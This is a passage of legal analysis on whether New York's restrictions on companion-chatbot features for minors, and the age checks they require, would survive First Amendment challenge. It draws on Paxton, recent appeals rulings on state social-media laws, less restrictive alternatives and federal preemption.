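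In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided 6–3 in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial websites when more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state's settled power to keep such material from minors includes the ordinary means of enforcing an age limit, such as asking for proof of age. He concluded that adults have no right to see the material without showing their age, and that the law burdens them only incidentally. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which Texas did not have to prove that filters work less well.

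Thomas distinguished the two earlier cases because the federal laws had banned speech and treated age checks only as a defense. He also noted that smartphones and streaming had made it much easier for children to find pornography. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the Texas law burdened adults' access to speech they had a right to see. She thought Texas might still have won, but only by showing that no less burdensome method would protect children equally well.

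### Whether *Paxton* covers warmth and memory

Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, argue that age checks are now spreading beyond pornography, as they had warned after *Paxton*. Article 48 would extend them much further. Of its twelve restricted features, only the one on sexually explicit material clearly fits Thomas's starting point. Outside a chatbot, a 16-year-old may lawfully hear a coach's praise, read a novel narrated by a lonely robot, or confide in a friend who remembers the conversation a week later.

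If the state cannot keep a kind of speech from minors, it has no valid age limit to enforce by checking adults' ages. The check then resembles the burden in *Ashcroft*, which *Paxton* distinguished but did not overrule. This is a serious problem for Article 48's rules on opinions and compliments.

New York's best reply is to compare a chatbot that imitates a friend to products that stores sell only to adults. Thomas noted that states routinely require proof of age for alcohol, tobacco and handguns. The state could add that words which are harmless elsewhere can have a different effect in a chatbot. For example, a chatbot can praise a user at any hour, every night, long after a coach's practice would have ended. But that argument is about the quantity of praise, and Article 48 restricts compliments regardless of how many the chatbot gives.

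The rule on memory is a better candidate for intermediate scrutiny because it regulates data more than words. It isn't fully content-neutral, though, because a judge would still have to decide whether the remembered information was personal.

Article 48 burdens adults less than the Texas law does in two ways. An adult who declines a check loses part of the chatbot rather than the whole website, and an email lookup may be enough. But people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and a dissenting judge in the Florida case discussed below warned that age checks on adults chill speech on "deeply personal, political, religious and familial matters", CBS News reported.

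### Appeals rulings on social media laws

When the SAFE rules came out in July, NetChoice called similar laws in other states "categorically unconstitutional". It had a good record in the trial courts. In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia wrote that NetChoice had challenged at least eight other state laws meant to protect minors online, and that courts had blocked nearly all of them. Appeals courts have been much more favorable to the states in 2026.

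| State law | Court and date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s | Trial court, 27 February 2026 | Blocked while the case continues | Probably violates the First Amendment |
| Ohio: parental consent for under-16s | Sixth Circuit, 18 June 2026 | State won 2–1 | The two judges in the majority disagreed |
| Tennessee: age checks for new account holders, parental consent for minors | Sixth Circuit, 28 August 2026 | Sent back to the trial judge, 2–1 | The judge had dismissed NetChoice's claims of harm too quickly |
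| Florida: no accounts under 14, parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit, 14 October 2026 | State won 3–0 | Probably neutral about content and not too burdensome |
| Georgia: age checks for all users, parental consent for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit, 15 October 2026 | State won 3–0 | NetChoice gave too little evidence about the law's full reach |

These rulings show which arguments have worked, but none of them binds the judge in Manhattan, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

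The Florida ruling is the most useful precedent for defending the SAFE for Kids Act. The judges found that Florida's law does not burden "substantially more speech than necessary" to protect minors from social media addiction, according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). The law applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one addictive feature, regardless of what the posts are about. New York's Act likewise depends on how a platform selects posts, and it is less restrictive because minors keep their accounts.

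In November 2025, the same court had already let Florida enforce the law for the time being. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) said the law targeted functions the state considered particularly addictive. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, writing that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. She also wrote the warning about adults' privacy quoted above.

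Georgia's law makes platforms verify every user's age, so it directly raises the objection that age checks fall on adults, but the court didn't rule on that objection. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law at once, so under *Moody* it had to show how the law applied across its full range. It named examples such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube but did not fully list even its own members that the law covered, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains. NetChoice can avoid that mistake in New York by supplying more evidence.

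The trial judge in Georgia had also found the phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague to tell platforms how to check ages. The Eleventh Circuit threw out that finding because NetChoice had never made the argument, not because the phrase was clear. The SAFE for Kids Act uses the same phrase. The attorney general's accuracy limits remove much of the uncertainty for methods that need certification, but Article 48's fallback standard requires only a "reasonable" method and sets no accuracy limits.

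### The divided ruling for Ohio

Ohio's win in June is a weaker precedent than it appears, because only one of the three judges found that the law survived strict scrutiny. Judge Eric Clay thought that test applied because officials had to consider a website's subject matter, such as music or celebrities, to decide whether the law covered it, and he concluded that the law passed. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed that Ohio should win, but only because NetChoice had not met its burden in a facial challenge, and she doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test. Judge Kevin Ritz thought the law failed strict scrutiny.

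Clay relied partly on evidence of harm to distinguish *Brown*, the video game case. The US Surgeon General and researchers had linked social media to depression and poor body image, whereas California's studies of games had shown only tiny effects. Masnick and Gellis overstate the weakness of this evidence when they object that the Surgeon General's report admits there is no causal evidence. Batchelder quoted the report's warning that most research was correlational, but she also described a randomized trial in which people who left a platform for four weeks felt better. When Facebook reached American colleges one after another, depression among students rose 9 percent over its earlier level and anxiety rose 12 percent. However, this evidence concerned young adults more than children.

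Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice, which had won a similar case in June. NetChoice indicated that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*).

Even Clay's reasoning would only partly support Article 48. He stressed that Ohio did not restrict which ideas a platform could show children, but Article 48 bars a chatbot from giving minors its opinions. He called parental consent a "marginal burden", but Article 48 gives parents no way to allow the restricted features. New York also has less research on chatbots than Ohio had on social media.

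Clay's opinion would be more helpful against the complaint that Article 48 is vague. He wrote that a court should strike down a law as vague on its face only if it is vague in all its applications, and that the standard is somewhat looser when a law carries only civil penalties, as Article 48 does. Its rule on flattery is unclear about a single compliment, but it plainly covers a chatbot that calls every student a genius.

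### Decisions the other way

A judge blocked the Virginia law less than two months after it took effect. The order is preliminary and doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). A one-hour limit also differs from an age check because it restricts how long a minor may use a whole platform.

An opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh may matter more. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while a lawsuit against it continued. Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, agreed with the result but said the law was probably unconstitutional. His opinion suggests that at least one member of the *Paxton* majority does not think *Paxton* settles the legality of age checks for ordinary social media.

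The Sixth Circuit's ruling on Tennessee's law, *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), helps companies that want an early order. The trial judge had found the threat to speech too uncertain to justify blocking the law, but two appellate judges said that a company need not wait for the harm to begin, and that compliance costs it can never recover may count as irreparable harm. They did not decide whether Tennessee's age checks violate the First Amendment. If the Manhattan judge follows this approach, NetChoice could ask for relief before 25 January, but it would still have to show that it is likely to win.

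California's SB 976 is the closest comparison to New York's Act. MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds* described the two as similar when the California law passed in 2024. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, let most of SB 976 stand but blocked a rule on hiding the number of "likes" from minors. It found the dispute over age checks premature because that part of the law would not take effect until 2027. New York's rules are final, so the Manhattan judge is less likely to find the question premature.

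The Ninth Circuit also decided that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that their particular feeds were expressive, because that depended on how each company's algorithm worked. Google and Meta filed their own suits two months later, according to PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law*. If James raises the same objection, individual companies may have to sue in New York too.

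### Less burdensome means

Under strict scrutiny, New York would have to explain why it needs to check adults at all. Intermediate scrutiny would give the state more leeway, but its case would still be weaker if a much less burdensome rule worked about as well, and challengers could propose several such rules.

| Alternative | What it would spare adults | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check only users whom the operator has reason to think are minors | Most adults would never see a check | Minors who seem like adults get through |
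| Ban some harmful features for everyone | No age check for those features | Suits only features that few adults want |
| Rely on parental controls | No age check for adults | Parents may not know which chatbots a child uses |
| Guarantee an anonymous method | A check would reveal much less | Such methods are not yet widely available |
| Restrict fewer features | Declining a check would cost less | Leaves out harms that build up slowly |

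The first alternative is already the law in most other states with rules for companion chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has a million adult users and 100,000 minors in New York, and its software flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults for a check. Only 50,000 adults would face a check, but the 10,000 minors the software missed would keep the restricted features. If a universal check wrongly passed 4 percent of minors, only 4,000 would keep those features, but up to 950,000 more adults would face a check.

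These figures are invented, but *Ashcroft* suggests that New York would need real ones. The state would have to prove that the less restrictive rule protects children less well, and OpenAI, for example, gives no error rate for its age prediction. The difference between the two rules may also be smaller than in the example, because certified age inference could spare many adults any effort under Article 48 too.

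Banning a chatbot feature for everyone would, like Article 47, require no age check. Such a ban would work best against chatbots encouraging suicide or claiming to be alive. It would also restrict adults' speech, so it isn't always milder than an age check. For flattery or opinions, a ban would be much worse, because adults could not get those features at all.

Parental controls resemble the filters in *Ashcroft* because they restrict one child's account without restricting adults. Clay rejected a similar proposal in Ohio because parents cannot keep up with every new platform. In Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens, a parent received no alert about self-harm, which also helps New York's case. But a single test of one product doesn't show that parental controls cannot work.

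An anonymous method would still be an age check, but it would address Rosenbaum's concern about identifying information. If suitable technology becomes common, the state would find it hard to defend a refusal to require an anonymous method. For now, the fallback's choice of methods and the duty to delete data are better evidence that New York tried to limit the burden.

### The operator's freedom to drop the features

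Operators can avoid age checks by removing the restricted features, which helps the state in one respect. No adult has to hand over a selfie merely to use a chatbot, and James can argue that any company that asks for one has chosen to. Texas websites could similarly avoid age checks, as Pornhub did by blocking visitors from the state, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law anyway.

But adults then lose the features altogether. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling anyone books that might corrupt young people, which left adults with only books fit for children. Article 48 doesn't impose such a ban, but its penalties could lead cautious operators to act as if it did.

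Operators' freedom to drop a feature rather than check ages would probably help New York under intermediate scrutiny, where a court asks how much speech the law burdens overall. It would help less under strict scrutiny, because it doesn't show that checking adults is the least restrictive way to protect children. If most operators removed the features in the law's first months, challengers could show a large loss to adults. If most instead offered an email lookup that took a few seconds, the state could argue that the burden was small.

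The choice of plaintiff will also matter. Two of the three Ohio judges held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users. A trade group might therefore have trouble arguing that listeners have a right to hear a chatbot, but a user could make that argument directly. An adult who confides in a chatbot under a false name would be a strong plaintiff, and could ask the court to sue under a pseudonym.

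### Federal preemption

Federal law could override Article 48 even if the First Amendment allows it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. But Congress could define child safety more narrowly than New York does, for example by protecting state rules on sexual material but not on flattery. Operators might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 federal law that stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's words. Reason reports that the judges in the Georgia case found that Section 230 did not block limits on a platform's own use of minors' data for advertising. Section 230 would be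 even harder to apply to a chatbot's compliments, because the chatbot composes them itself.
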